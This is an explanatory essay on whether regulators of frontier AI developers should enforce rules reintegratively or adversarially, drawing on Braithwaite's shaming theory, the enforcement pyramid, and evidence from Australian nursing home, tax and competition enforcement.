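# Should regulators of frontier AI developers use reintegrative or adversarial enforcement?

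## What reintegrative and adversarial enforcement mean

Regulatory enforcement is what a public authority does after it finds that a company has broken a rule. Officials may warn the company, agree with it on a plan to fix the problem, fine it, sue it or shut it down. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have begun to regulate frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Regulators therefore have to decide how to respond when a developer breaks a safety rule, and what attitude to take toward it.

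Regulators in older industries have used two main styles of enforcement. In reintegrative enforcement, officials condemn the violation clearly, treat the company with respect, and restore its good standing once it has repaired the harm. In adversarial enforcement, they treat the company as an opponent and use compulsion, litigation and penalties.

The choice is harder for AI than for something like restaurant hygiene, because officials can observe so little themselves. A developer's own engineers train the model, test it before release and read the logs when something goes wrong, while officials mostly see what the company shows them. Officials can send an information request (a formal demand for documents or answers, backed by a power to penalize false or missing replies), but they have to know what to ask for. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its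 advice to policymakers on the assumptions that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, that the risks change fast and nobody understands them well, and that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices but have incentives that diverge from the public interest. These are assumptions rather than findings, and the paper accepts that anyone who rejects them might reasonably want a heavier set of detailed rules.

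If the assumptions hold, oversight depends on people inside the company reporting what went wrong, including things no outsider would have discovered, and on the company spending money on safety beyond what the rules specify. A regulator cannot easily force either. A good enforcement style produces both, and it also has to deal with a company that hides an incident or breaks its word.

### Braithwaite's theory of shaming

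The reintegrative style takes its name from *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989), a book by the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. The book offers a general theory of crime, but the theory grew out of research on companies. Braithwaite explains in the chapter *Reintegrative shaming and white collar crime* that he fashioned it from work on white-collar crime with the legal scholar Brent Fisse and others.

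"Shaming" here covers any expression of disapproval that is meant to cause, or does cause, remorse in the offender or condemnation from people who learn of the shaming. Humiliation is only one form of it. As Harris and Maruna point out in *Shame, shaming and restorative justice* (2006), a conversation between parents and a child about how an act affected others can count. A court's fine can also count, to the extent that it expresses disapproval.

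Braithwaite's *Shame and Modernity* (1993) distinguishes two kinds of shaming by how they treat the offender. In stigmatizing shaming, the community makes the offender an outcast, lets the label "criminal" override every other identity, and stops respecting the person. In reintegrative shaming, people condemn the act while maintaining their relationship with the offender, then forgive them, often through a recognized ceremony that removes the label. Braithwaite predicts that reintegrative shaming reduces offending and that stigmatizing shaming increases it.

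In Braithwaite's theory, shaming works mainly through conscience. He observes that most people never weigh the consequences of committing murder because they would never consider doing it. Disapproval from people who still respect the offender helps build this kind of conscience, and an offender who expects forgiveness can more easily admit guilt. Fear of losing the good opinion of those they are close to also deters people, but Braithwaite ranks this below conscience. In *Why and how does shaming work?* (1989), he drew support from the deterrence research of the 1970s and 1980s. He found reasonable evidence that the certainty of punishment matters, little evidence that its severity does, and a much stronger effect from informal sanctions than from legal ones. He attributed this stronger effect to people caring more about their standing with close acquaintances than about what officials think.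 Extending this reasoning from individuals to a company with a legal department is a large step.

On this theory, stigma backfires partly because it pushes offenders towards a subculture of other outcasts, who supply reasons for doing what used to be unthinkable. It also backfires by provoking defiance, a mechanism that later researchers worked out more fully. In his chapter of *Regulatory Theory* (2017), the criminologist Nathan Harris reviews studies in which people who accept responsibility for a wrong are more likely to make amends, while people who deny it turn their unresolved shame into anger at others. Respectful treatment makes it easier to accept responsibility, so the reintegrative approach can help offenders work through their shame and end up with less of it.

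Nearly a decade after the book, Hay (1998), in *Parental Sanctions and Delinquent Behavior*, complained that researchers had hardly tested the theory, largely because Braithwaite had defined its key concepts so loosely. Harris notes that Braithwaite himself also set a limit on the theory, which holds only to the degree that people agree the conduct should be prohibited. People agree less about a reporting deadline for AI incidents than about murder, and an engineer who thinks the deadline is arbitrary will not feel much remorse about missing it. A regulator who wants to use shame in a new industry may first have to persuade people that the rule makes sense.

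### What shame could mean for a company

Companies do not feel shame, though the people who work in them may. Braithwaite once doubted that the worry about stigma applied to business at all. In *The family model of the criminal process* (1989), he quotes an earlier piece he wrote with the criminologist Gilbert Geis. They accepted that stigma might push a street offender further into a criminal self-image, but thought corporate offenders likely to see themselves as "unfairly maligned pillars of respectability", whatever anyone called them. If that is right, a regulator can denounce a company harshly without leading the people in it to see themselves as criminals.

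The case for taking corporate shame more seriously starts with the interviews in Fisse and Braithwaite's *The Impact of Publicity on Corporate Offenders*, a study of 17 large corporations that had been through publicity crises. Executives mostly valued a good reputation for its own sake, and cared deeply about bad publicity even though serious damage to profits was not widespread. An economist might dismiss this professed concern for reputation as humbug. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres concede that some of it is, but argue that anyone who explains every sacrifice for honesty as hidden self-interest has made the self-interest claim impossible to test.

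More usefully, they treat a company as a mix of people who want to comply and people who do not. Often the same manager wants to comply on some days and not on others. Braithwaite watched many encounters in which a coal mine's safety director or a nursing home's director of nursing took the inspector aside, described a hazard that head office would not pay to fix, and said that it would pay if the inspector insisted. The manager would then point the inspector to the relevant files. These conversations produced both disclosure and spending on safety. The counterpart at an AI developer might be a researcher with a worrying test result and no budget to follow it up.

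Applying the four mechanisms to AI developers takes some guesswork. The relevant consciences would be those of safety researchers, lawyers and the executives who sign the reports. Attachment would mean caring about the respect of officials, peers at other laboratories and the people the company hopes to hire. Defiance might be undramatic, with staff answering exactly the question asked, lawyers editing every incident note, and nobody volunteering anything. Of the four, the hostile subculture has the strongest support in research on business. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on work by Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan, who found that mostly punitive regulation encourages firms to organize against it and teach one another methods of legal resistance.

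A regulator using reintegrative enforcement can still criticize a company publicly. In *Zero Tolerance, Naming and Shaming*, Braithwaite and Drahos argue against zero tolerance for the crimes of the powerful but defend naming and shaming the offenders. A large corporation may not notice disapproval unless officials express it loudly.

### Severity and stigma are different scales

How much a sanction hurts is separate from whether it brands the company as bad, though people often confuse the two. Suppose the law gives a developer 15 days to report a serious safety incident. A filter that should block requests for help with biological weapons fails for a weekend. Nobody is harmed, the engineers repair the filter, and the company reports the failure on day 40.

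Officials could fine the company $50 million and treat it with respect. In their notice, they would explain that other developers might have had the same fault and needed to know, credit the company for coming forward before anyone asked, and promise to close the matter once a new reporting procedure has passed an audit. Or they could impose the same fine with hostility, announcing that the company is reckless and dishonest and treating everything it files from then on as probably false. They could also send a warning without a fine, stating plainly that the delay was wrong and setting dates for a repair plan. Or they could take no action.

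| Response to the late report | Severity | Disapproval of the delay | Stigma | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful fine | High | Clear | Low | Reintegrative |
| Hostile fine | High | Clear | High | Stigmatizing |
| Warning with a repair plan | Low | Clear | Low | Reintegrative |
| No action | None | None | None | Permissive |

The two fines cost the company the same amount, but only the respectful one gives it a way to regain good standing. Unlike the decision to do nothing, the warning expresses disapproval. Both cost the company little, which is probably why people mistake the reintegrative style for softness. By Braithwaite's reasoning, permissive enforcement should fail because it tolerates the violation without disapproval, so nobody has told the company's staff that they did anything wrong. Harris points to a parallel in research on raising children, where authoritative parents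 get better results than permissive or authoritarian ones.

Even the stigma column is a simplification. In 1989 Braithwaite treated stigmatization and reintegration as opposite ends of one scale. *From reintegrative shaming to restorative institutional hybridity* (Forsyth and Valerie Braithwaite, 2020) reports that by 2001 empirical research had shown this was often wrong, and that an authority could use either one alone or both together. So a regulator who deletes the insults from a press release reduces the stigma, but still has to design a way for the company to recover its standing.

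Adversarial enforcement has no row in the table because it describes a method, and either fine could come at the end of a lawsuit. A regulator can sue, win a penalty, confirm that the company has since fixed the problem and declare the matter over, which is both adversarial and fairly reintegrative. The strict opposite of reintegrative enforcement is stigmatizing enforcement, which labels the violator as bad and offers no route back to good standing. Officials can stigmatize a company without legal action, for example by calling its managers liars at a conference. Adversarial enforcement may or may not stigmatize, though lawyers who spend two years proving that a company behaved badly will not find it easy to welcome the company back.

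### The deterrence account

The main rival to Braithwaite's theory needs no psychology of shame. On the deterrence account, a firm complies when the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking the rule:

*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the probability that the regulator detects and penalizes the violation, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *G* is what the firm gains by violating. Scholars call the effect specific deterrence when the penalty discourages the punished firm from violating again, and general deterrence when it discourages other firms from violating.

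In the late-report example, suppose that staying silent protects a product launch worth $20 million to the company. If the penalty is $50 million, complying is in the company's financial interest only if the chance of detection is above 40 percent. If officials would discover only one in ten hidden incidents, the penalty has to exceed $200 million. Legislators often cap fines well below that level, and firms try to avoid getting caught. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes 1998), a survey of the economics of environmental enforcement, lists the same difficulties of poor information, limits on penalties, and evasion.

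For AI, *p* depends heavily on the firm itself, because a company that reports an incident raises the probability of detection to one. If officials then charge the full $50 million, the honest company pays all of it, while a silent one faces an expected cost of $5 million. A regulator that relies on deterrence alone therefore needs either its own way to find hidden incidents or a discount for self-reporting, meaning a firm's disclosure of its own violation.

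The accounts differ most sharply over the two fines in the invented case. If enforcement works only by deterrence, the hostile fine should work at least as well as the respectful one, since it adds bad publicity to the $50 million. Braithwaite would expect it to work worse, at least on the people inside the firm who were inclined to report. The accounts also differ over the warning. A pure deterrence theorist would expect a letter that carries no penalty to change nothing, unless the firm reads it as a sign of penalties to come.

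### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite tried to avoid choosing between the two accounts. They observe that some corporate actors comply only when it pays, while most comply most of the time because it is the law. Persuasion alone fails with calculating people because they exploit it, and mostly punitive enforcement fails with people who are trying to be responsible because officials insult them by assuming the worst. A regulator can rarely tell in advance which kind of person it is dealing with.

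Their answer is the enforcement pyramid, which Braithwaite had first proposed in an earlier book. It is a series of increasingly severe responses, which officials escalate only as far as the firm's conduct requires. Their example has persuasion at the broad base, followed by a warning letter if persuasion fails. Next come civil fines, then criminal prosecution, then a shutdown or temporary suspension of the firm's license, and at the peak the permanent loss of the license. The width of each layer represents its share of enforcement activity, so most cases should end at the bottom. They care about the pyramid's shape more than the particular responses, which vary by industry. They say the ones in this example would not suit banking.

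They give several reasons for starting with persuasion. It takes fewer resources than punishment, and inspectors who prosecute every violation spend more time in court than in mines. Punishment also encourages firms to look for loopholes that defy the spirit of the rules, and officials respond by writing ever more specific rules. Where technology changes too quickly for detailed regulations to keep up, they argue, officials have to rely on persuasion. They were not writing about AI, but this last point fits an industry in which Schuett and colleagues assume many safety practices are still nascent.

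The upper layers of the pyramid are for firms that persuasion does not move. In his chapter of *Regulatory Theory*, Braithwaite matches the layers to different kinds of actor. Near the base, officials and the firm discuss the harm and agree on how to repair it, which suits people of good will. Deterrent penalties in the middle suit people who calculate whether complying is in their interest. Incapacitation at the top, such as taking away a license, is for managers who are irrational or incompetent, like a nuclear plant manager who lacks engineering knowledge that no fine can supply. Officials also return to the lower layers once a firm reforms. This connects the pyramid to the theory of shaming, because a firm can recover its standing from any layer below the top, provided that officials have not stigmatized it while escalating.

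*Responsive Regulation* argues that persuasion at the base of the enforcement pyramid works because the regulator can impose severe sanctions if it fails. Ayres and Braithwaite call the ideal regulator a "benign big gun", an agency with enormous powers that it seldom has to use. They argue for this partly from a model of repeated dealings, in which the regulator cooperates until the firm cheats, and partly from fairness. If an inspector waives the penalty for a first lapse but warns that a second will go to the prosecutors, the manager is more likely to accept a later prosecution as fair. They also cite Chester Bowles, who helped to run price controls in the United States during the Second World War. He reckoned that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably obey too, but only if the threat to the dishonest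 5 percent was credible. These numbers are one official's impression, but if they are even roughly right, most firms' compliance depends on a credible threat to those that cheat.

Regulators need intermediate measures as well as severe ones. Some agencies have only one real power, such as taking a television station off the air, and it is so drastic that they can hardly ever use it. Firms know this, so they have little reason to take the threat seriously. Intermediate measures give officials a credible next step. Rising penalties and more frequent inspections also remove a firm's incentive to draw out negotiations to put off the cost of compliance.

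Braithwaite concedes that soft measures without follow-through have a poor record. American prosecutors have often agreed to treat drug companies more lightly in return for new internal compliance systems, and Pfizer went through one failed agreement after another. He blames these failures on prosecutors' offices knowing less about the industry than a specialist regulator does. He may be right, but the agreements added paperwork and protected the public little more than permissive enforcement would have.

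Ayres and Braithwaite's 1992 book gave evidence that some regulators combine huge powers with a soft approach, but it did not directly test whether the powers make the soft approach work. Braithwaite and the criminologist Peter Grabosky had sorted 96 Australian regulatory agencies by how they enforced the law. One cluster, which included the Reserve Bank and the broadcasting regulator, had huge powers but never or hardly ever used them or prosecuted anyone. Ayres and Braithwaite say themselves that the data could not measure how effective the agencies were, so the pattern does not show that firms behaved better as a result. Braithwaite and his colleagues later tested the theory of shaming more directly, in nursing homes.

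## Nursing home inspections in Australia

Until 1987, Australia's states ran nursing home inspections that emphasized inputs, such as staffing levels and the linen in the cupboards. The federal government then took over and replaced the old rules with 31 standards about residents' lives, covering health care, privacy, dignity, freedom of choice and safety. Braithwaite, his colleague Toni Makkai and several others studied the new system from its first years. One of their papers is the most direct test of reintegrative shaming on regulated organizations.

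### How the researchers tested the theory

Under the new system, a team of at least two inspectors, one of them a trained nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in each home. The team rated every standard as met, requiring action or requiring urgent action, then met the managers to discuss the ratings and work out plans to fix any problems. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, converted the ratings into a compliance score from 0 to 31. Inspectors visited 410 homes in the first round and returned to 341 of them, mostly 18 to 20 months later. The statistical model predicted the second score while holding the first constant, in order to measure change in compliance.

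In *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), Makkai and Braithwaite asked inspectors about their attitudes to homes that broke the rules and sorted the inspection teams into reintegrative, stigmatizing and tolerant groups. The tolerant teams correspond to the permissive style.

Compliance improved significantly in homes visited by reintegrative teams and fell by about the same amount in homes visited by stigmatizing teams. Homes visited by tolerant teams came out in between. *Shaming, Shame and Recidivism* (Murphy and Harris 2007) reports that compliance fell under tolerant teams too, which is consistent with this ranking if it fell by less than under stigmatizing teams. Inspectors who condemned violations respectfully therefore did better than inspectors who let them pass, and hostile inspectors did worst. *Reintegrative Shaming, Shame, and Criminal Justice*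 (Harris 2006) called this probably the strongest support for reintegrative shaming theory up to that time.

The 1994 paper also reports that reintegrative shaming had a stronger effect on compliance where the home and the inspection team were interdependent, and no effect where they had no link. This result should worry any distant regulator, and it fits the weight that Braithwaite's theory gives to the opinion of people close to the offender.

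The 1996 paper measured inspectors' behavior more directly by asking them how often they used eight kinds of praise, such as crediting a home for putting residents first. Homes improved more after visits from teams that praised more. A team one standard deviation higher on the praise scale could expect a home to meet about one and a half more of the 31 standards, a modest but useful gain. Makkai and Braithwaite also tested whether homes improved when managers felt that inspectors had treated them fairly. An overall measure of fairness did not predict improvement, and the only aspect of fairness that did was a manager's sense of having some control over the process.

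### Trust and fear of penalties

In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), Braithwaite and Makkai used the same 410 homes to examine the worry that companies may take advantage of inspectors who trust them. They found that compliance improved after inspections in which managers believed the inspectors trusted them. Braithwaite takes this as support for starting at the base of the enforcement pyramid.

However, the inspectors sensibly intervened more in homes that were untrustworthy and at risk of slipping into poor care. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the homes they trusted may have been the most likely to improve anyway.

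The team also tested the deterrence account, with a fuller version of its formula:

Compliance = *a* + *b* × (*D* × *P*₁ × *S*₁ + … + *D* × *P*₅ × *S*₅) + *e*

*D* is the manager's estimate of the chance that the authorities will detect a violation. Each *P* is the estimated chance that they will then impose a particular sanction, and each *S* is how severe the manager thinks that sanction would be. The constant is *a*, and the error is *e*. The five sanctions were a halt to federal funding for new residents, loss of the annual funding increase for inflation, loss of all federal funding, prosecution with a $2,000 fine, and loss of the home's license. If fear of punishment drives compliance, *b* should be clearly positive. In the 1996 paper it was 0.01, with a standard error of 0.02, making it statistically indistinguishable from zero.

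Braithwaite and Makkai's *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991) found partial support for the idea that managers who thought detection more certain ran more compliant homes. The pattern appeared in both inspectors' records and managers' own reports. The certainty and severity of sanctions did not predict compliance on either measure. Makkai and Braithwaite's *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (1994), which followed the homes over time, again partly confirmed the effect of detection.

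Recent American research reached a similar conclusion. Inspectors there typically arrive unannounced, but they follow a fairly predictable schedule. Using detailed records on staffing, care and health, *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) found that homes make less effort just after an inspection, when another is unlikely. Some of their effort therefore depended on when the next inspection was due, even if inspectors had also made them more conscientious.

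The Australian tests provide little evidence about agencies that regularly impose penalties large enough to hurt, so they don't show that penalties never work. Australian officials rarely used the sanctions they had, and $2,000 is a small fine for a business.

How a penalty works may matter as much as its size. The head of an American nursing home trade association told the researchers that an owner who resents a fine will pay it by cutting the budget for food or medical supplies. A trade association has an interest in saying this, but the danger is real wherever the people a rule protects depend on the firm that pays the fine. Homes in both countries rarely appealed against a ban on new residents, which costs a home money for as long as it lasts. A New Jersey inspector explained that the ban ends as soon as the home fixes the problem, so the managers feel in control.

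### Ritualism

A nursing home can satisfy a rule without improving its care. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) calls this ritualism, a term from the sociologist Robert Merton. A ritualistic firm accepts the procedures a regulator set up to achieve a goal, but loses sight of the goal.

Their worst example comes from a large American city. The researchers accompanied inspectors to a home after a paramedic complained that two nurses had stood waiting for an ambulance instead of trying to resuscitate a man whose heart had stopped. The man died. The inspectors found rodent droppings, nurses untrained in resuscitation, and blank medication sheets that a doctor and a pharmacist had signed in advance.

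In an earlier round of enforcement, officials had ordered this home to write goals into each resident's care plan. The home had complied on paper, by choosing goals that were easy to meet and had little to do with good care. One resident's goal was to keep food out of her purse three days a week, and another's was to smoke in his room on only three days.

The inspectors thought the authorities should probably close the home. But they responded weakly, because a lawyer for another home had recently given them a rough time and they did not want to repeat the experience. The adversarial system had led the home to produce paperwork and had worn out the inspectors who were supposed to see through it.

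Ritualism occurs under friendly regulators too. In 1997 Australia replaced its inspection program with an accreditation system that asked homes to show continuous improvement. Braithwaite and colleagues noticed that one director of nursing kept a list of improvements in the front of her notebook and another in the back, which she was saving for the next visit. They also heard of homes that let something get worse so they could improve it later. Near the end of one visit, an inspector who was short of time asked for three improvements to write down under one of the standards.

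The US government's five-star ratings have given American homes a similar opportunity, because they combine inspection results and staffing levels with clinical measures that the homes report themselves. Research described by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health found that most homes had raised their ratings over time, but that much of the rise came from the self-reported measures rather than from more staff or better inspection results. Some of the reported gains may be real, but a regulator that scores AI developers on the results of their own safety tests should expect those scores to rise faster than scores based on other measures.

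### Australia, England and the United States

*Regulating Aged Care* draws on inspections in three countries over three decades. It does not pick a best system, and argues that each one had both useful and harmful features. Its evidence is somewhat hard to fit into a simple contrast between kindness and punishment.

The case against the American approach is that it too often produced paperwork. American homes had to write a plan of correction after an inspection, and the researchers found that these plans were commonly ritualistic. English action plans in the late 1980s were perfunctory, while the plans Australian homes agreed with their inspectors in the same period led to larger improvements. Australian and English officials also did more than American ones to check that homes had carried out their plans. Of 405 Australian directors of nursing, 70 percent said that the first inspection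 had increased their motivation to improve care, and only 3 percent said that it had discouraged them. Homes also trained their staff more and brought in outside consultants, which is the closest the evidence comes to showing that the Australian style led homes to spend money on quality.

The American system also did some things better. American inspectors arrived unannounced, while Australian homes usually had notice. Complaints in America routinely led to inspections and often to fines, while Australian officials mostly steered complaints into dispute resolution. American managers also did not openly defy punitive regulation. When inspectors found faults that the nurses disputed, American managers tended to give in, while Australian managers tended to argue. This does not fit well with the idea that punishment breeds resistance, although giving in without agreeing is a likely route to ritualism.

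American regulators still rely mainly on fines. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) counts 8,402 fines against nursing homes in 2023, 74 percent of all federal enforcement actions that year. Most accrued daily until the home complied, and these averaged $30,720. Patrick Schumacher, who wrote the report, told Corporate Crime Reporter that a lot of research finds substandard care in many American homes. Nobody knows how much worse care would be without the fines.

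### What happened when inspectors stopped disapproving

Australia's inspection system declined after the period that Makkai and Braithwaite studied. The officials who designed it had meant to interpret the standards more strictly as homes improved, but the government came to treat them as minimum standards and took pride as the percentage of homes that complied rose each year. Two industry associations competed to be the tougher opponent of the inspectors, and one kept dossiers on individual inspectors. A new government then introduced the accreditation system, which the industry had wanted.

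By the mid-2000s, inspectors under that system recorded compliance in more than 99 percent of their assessments of individual standards. On one visit, all three inspectors privately agreed that the poor care worried them, then gave the managers some praise and no criticism. They were polite but had become permissive, and the earlier finding about praise gives no reason to think that praise alone would have helped. Braithwaite and colleagues described the system as captured, meaning that the regulator had drifted toward serving the firms it oversaw. They still thought the system's emphasis on improvement did some good.

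The researchers also saw what a determined inspector could do without the threat of a penalty. In 2005 an inspector on a routine visit noticed an old dressing on a resident's wound. She asked the resident about it, searched the home's records, looked up other residents with wounds and found that the staff had failed to follow up each one properly. The acting head of nursing was furious and told her to "eat it". A company manager insisted on sitting in while the inspector questioned an employee. The inspector was about to take a job in the industry, which might have given her a reason to go easy, but she stayed calm, gave the home another chance to show she was wrong and recorded the failure. The researchers knew that no sanction would follow, but the finding mattered intensely to everyone present because it cast doubt on the nurses' professional competence.

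This kind of detective work catches poor records, but deliberate concealment is harder to find. One advocacy organization told the researchers it believed staff had sexually assaulted residents in 22 percent of the homes in its state, though this was not a measured rate. Advocates said managers normally covered up such assaults. By 2006, the government had evidently stopped expecting homes to volunteer the worst cases. After a series of rape allegations that year, it announced that homes would have to report serious assaults, staff would undergo police checks, and whistleblowers would have some protection.

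### How strong the evidence is

The researchers could not run a randomized trial, so inspectors with different attitudes may have visited different kinds of homes. Both inspection styles and quality of care varied between states. The 1996 models control for the state and for each home's first score, but they cannot account for everything that might both make a team hostile and make a home get worse.

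Some of the groups are also small, because the analysis divides at most 341 homes among three inspection styles and then by whether each home had a link to the team. The project had usable questionnaires from only about 190 inspectors, and many must have visited several homes, so one unusual team could influence several results. The project finished surveying inspectors in 1992, after the second round of data collection had begun. If the researchers used that survey to sort the teams, some inspectors may have become hostile because the homes they inspected kept failing.

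Inspectors also produced the compliance scores, so a friendly team might have marked generously. To check, the researchers sent their own nurses to rate 50 homes at the same time as the government's inspectors. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.93 to 0.96, high enough to make simple favoritism unlikely. But both groups could still have missed the same problems. In the early years, inspectors rated 94 percent of homes as managing residents' pain properly, while Braithwaite and colleagues believed they were seeing residents in needless pain. They thought American inspectors were clearly better at checking for pain.

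Later American work gives the idea some support. *Managing in the Regulatory Thicket*, by Anna Amirkhanyan and colleagues, surveyed how managers understood and felt about regulation. According to American University, organizations are more likely to cooperate when they see regulators as fair and competent, and homes that use the federal rules to monitor their own care tend to perform better. But good homes may simply have less reason to resent inspectors. *Managing in the Regulatory Thicket* also warns that too much attention to outside expectations can leave managers less able to solve their own problems, which is close to the worry about ritualism.

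Tests of the theory outside nursing homes have produced mixed results. In the studies Harris reviews, stigma predicted more bullying among schoolchildren and more expected offending among adults. Reintegrative shaming predicted less bullying but did not predict less offending in the adult study. The evidence that stigma does harm therefore seems somewhat stronger than the evidence that reintegration helps.

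### From a nursing home to an AI developer

The most important limits on applying these findings to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars are who hears the disapproval and what inspectors can see. The Australian homes were small. The director of nursing was the chief executive, met the inspectors in person, and could change how staff treated wounds the next morning. She also usually agreed with the inspectors. In 42 percent of homes, the director accepted their ratings on all 31 standards, and most people in the industry thought the standards were right.

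At a frontier AI developer, a regulator's criticism may go to a lawyer who has no say over when the company releases a model. The executives who do decide may never meet an official, and may think the rule being enforced is pointless. In the Australian study, reintegrative shaming had no effect where the home and the inspectors had no relationship. A regulator that wants to use this style on an AI company would first have to build a relationship with those executives.

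Nursing home inspectors could also discover a lot by walking around. They could look under a dressing or ask a resident whether anyone had changed it. An official who spent six and a half hours at an AI developer would learn less this way, because they would mostly see people working at computers. This is a serious disadvantage even for a friendlier regulator, because the certainty of detection was the only part of deterrence that seemed to affect nursing home managers.

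Repeated disapproval does not seem to have been enough to change Bupa, one of Australia's larger nursing home companies. A commentary on the news site HelloCare (2019) described how inspectors had sent Bupa critical reports and written warnings for months and years, apparently without getting its management to act. It compared the regulator to a tiger that, "even if it had teeth, had a very soft bite". The commentary relied on press reports and did not test what harsher treatment would have achieved, but Bupa resembles a large AI company more than the small homes in the 1994 study do.

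## Tax and competition enforcement in Australia

After the nursing home studies, Australian researchers studied taxpayers and then large companies, and asked how regulators had treated them and what they did afterwards. The large companies resemble AI developers more closely than nursing homes do, because they have lawyers, access to ministers and reputations that newspapers write about.

### Taxpayers branded as cheats

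In 1998 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) began a crackdown on schemes that promoters had sold to the public mainly as a way to cut tax. In one scheme, Oracle, an investor put $10,000 into a business that ran personal development workshops and borrowed another $30,000 from the promoter's finance company. The investor then claimed the full $40,000 as a deduction, for a tax refund of up to $19,400. Because the loan had to be repaid only from the business's proceeds, some investors gained $9,400 even if the workshops never earned anything.

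The ATO sent tens of thousands of people letters saying that they had broken the law, owed penalties on top of the tax, and had two weeks to pay. The average bill was reportedly more than A$75,000. Many said their accountants had assured them the schemes were legitimate, and they particularly resented the implication that they were tax cheats. Most refused to pay. A parliamentary committee criticized the ATO's heavy-handed tactics, and the ATO eventually waived the penalties and interest.

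Before the ATO made that final offer, Murphy and Harris sent questionnaires to a random sample of 1,250 of these taxpayers and got 652 usable replies. Five questions measured how reintegrative or stigmatizing the enforcement had felt, including whether the ATO treated people with dignity and respect and whether it would ever change its mind about someone it had branded as non-compliant. Four more covered how the experience had changed respondents' behavior, including whether they had stopped declaring all their income.

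The survey also separated acknowledged shame, where people said they felt guilty or thought they had done wrong, from displaced shame, where they said they were angry with the ATO and wanted to get even. A single question asked whether they had wanted to put matters right.

People who felt reintegrated reported less evasion, with a correlation of −0.21, where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect inverse link. People who felt stigmatized were much more likely to displace their shame into anger, and those who did reported somewhat more evasion. This path accounts for about a third of the total link, based on multiplying its coefficients. People who wanted to put matters right reported slightly less evasion.

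Contrary to the theory, acknowledged shame had no direct link to later evasion, and people who felt reintegrated acknowledged slightly less shame. Murphy and Harris suggest that some people who rated the ATO kindly may have thought it did not really disapprove of them, in which case their ratings partly measured permissiveness. All the measures together explained only 7 percent of the variation in reported evasion.

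The survey cannot show that stigma caused anyone to evade tax. It measured feelings and behavior at the same time, so people already inclined to evade tax may have remembered the ATO as more hostile. It also relied on people admitting to an offense, and one of the four questions about behavior asked whether they were now more defiant toward the ATO, which nearly repeats the question of whether they were angry.

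Murphy and Harris combined the answers about respect and stigma into one scale because the two were correlated, so they could not tell whether respect had helped or stigma had done harm. Harris separated the two in interviews with 720 people caught driving over the alcohol limit in the Australian Capital Territory. Some had gone to court and others to a family group conference, a form of restorative justice. Those who went to conferences found them more reintegrative than court but no less stigmatizing.

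Murphy and Harris describe an experiment by the psychologist Michael Wenzel that provides better evidence about cause. Wenzel worked with the ATO to send different reminder letters to random samples of small businesses that had failed to file a quarterly statement. The standard letter stressed penalties. One alternative showed consideration for the taxpayer while making clear that the statement was overdue, and another explained the obligation and why the ATO was pursuing it. Both alternatives got more businesses to file and drew fewer complaints. Filing a late form is easy, though, and a polite letter might achieve much less where compliance means delaying a product.

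### How competition officials made small fines hurt

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) dealt with companies that stood to lose a lot of money by obeying the law. Part of its job is to break up cartels, groups of competitors that secretly fix prices or share out customers. *The “Compliance” Trap* (Parker, 2006) draws on 83 interviews with ACCC staff, lawyers and business people, and focuses on four cartels in freight, concrete, electrical transformers and fire protection. Everyone involved regarded these as among the ACCC's most successful cases.

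Parker starts from what the legal scholar John Coffee called the deterrence trap, in which fines are either too small to deter or too large for the firm to pay. Parker cites an estimate that authorities catch only one cartel in six or seven, so a fine would need to be at least six times the gain to deter. Estimated profits were more than twice the penalties in the transformers case and more than 50 times the penalties in the fire protection case. At that detection rate, the fire protection penalties would have had to be over 300 times larger to deter. But many of the fire protection firms were small and could not have paid even the existing legal maximum. A fine big enough to deter would have bankrupted them and harmed employees and creditors who had done nothing wrong.

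The ACCC found other ways to put pressure on firms. It publicized its cases, pursued individual managers as well as companies, and usually insisted on a compliance program with an independent audit. The freight company TNT settled in one afternoon, after its chief executive met the ACCC's chair, Allan Fels, without lawyers. The ACCC first suggested A$23 million and accepted A$6 million. A company insider told Parker that newspapers had run at least one story a week about the litigation, and that distracting the managers had cost far more than the legal fees.

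These methods got some results. Specialist lawyers said that clients were paying them for more and more preventive work, such as training staff and looking for violations before the ACCC did. This spending on compliance is the equivalent of the safety spending an AI regulator would want to see. But in several later cases, the ACCC found that cartel members had known all about the earlier penalties and carried on.

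### The compliance trap

Publicity only hurts a company if the public thinks it did something wrong. To make its small fines a deterrent, the ACCC therefore had to present cartels as immoral, and it campaigned to make them a crime. But Australian businesses had treated price agreements as normal until the 1970s, and the law still imposed only civil penalties. Many executives accepted that violations carried penalties without accepting that committing one made them wrongdoers.

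They therefore saw the ACCC's approach as unfair. TNT admitted the conduct in order to settle, but announced that it had dropped its defense for purely commercial reasons and accepted no guilt. Lawyers complained that officials opened investigations with an information request when they could have telephoned first. One lawyer supposed that the officials feared tipping people off and giving them time to shred documents. An AI regulator seeking a company's internal logs would face the same choice, and calling first would be risky if the company had something to hide.

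Even a cooperative offender could feel stigmatized. Robert Wilson ran a family transformer company and cooperated fully from the day the ACCC contacted him. He told Parker he had known he was breaking the law, but joined the cartels to keep his factories running and save Australian jobs after his workforce had shrunk from 350 to 190. When the first four companies' cases ended, Fels told the press that the cartel had illegally gained tens of millions of dollars by pushing up prices. The ACCC had not given the court evidence that prices rose, and Wilson objected publicly. Parker acknowledges that offenders may describe their motives too favorably. Even so, a company that admits wrongdoing and is then called a profiteer has less reason to admit it again, and other companies will notice how it was treated.

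Parker argues that this kind of resentment weakens many firms' initial willingness to comply and leads big firms to lobby against the regulator. Business complaints prompted a government review that changed the ACCC's procedures. A deputy commissioner known for vigorous enforcement was not reappointed, and the post stayed empty for three years. The government gave Fels a shortened final term and replaced him with someone business liked better.

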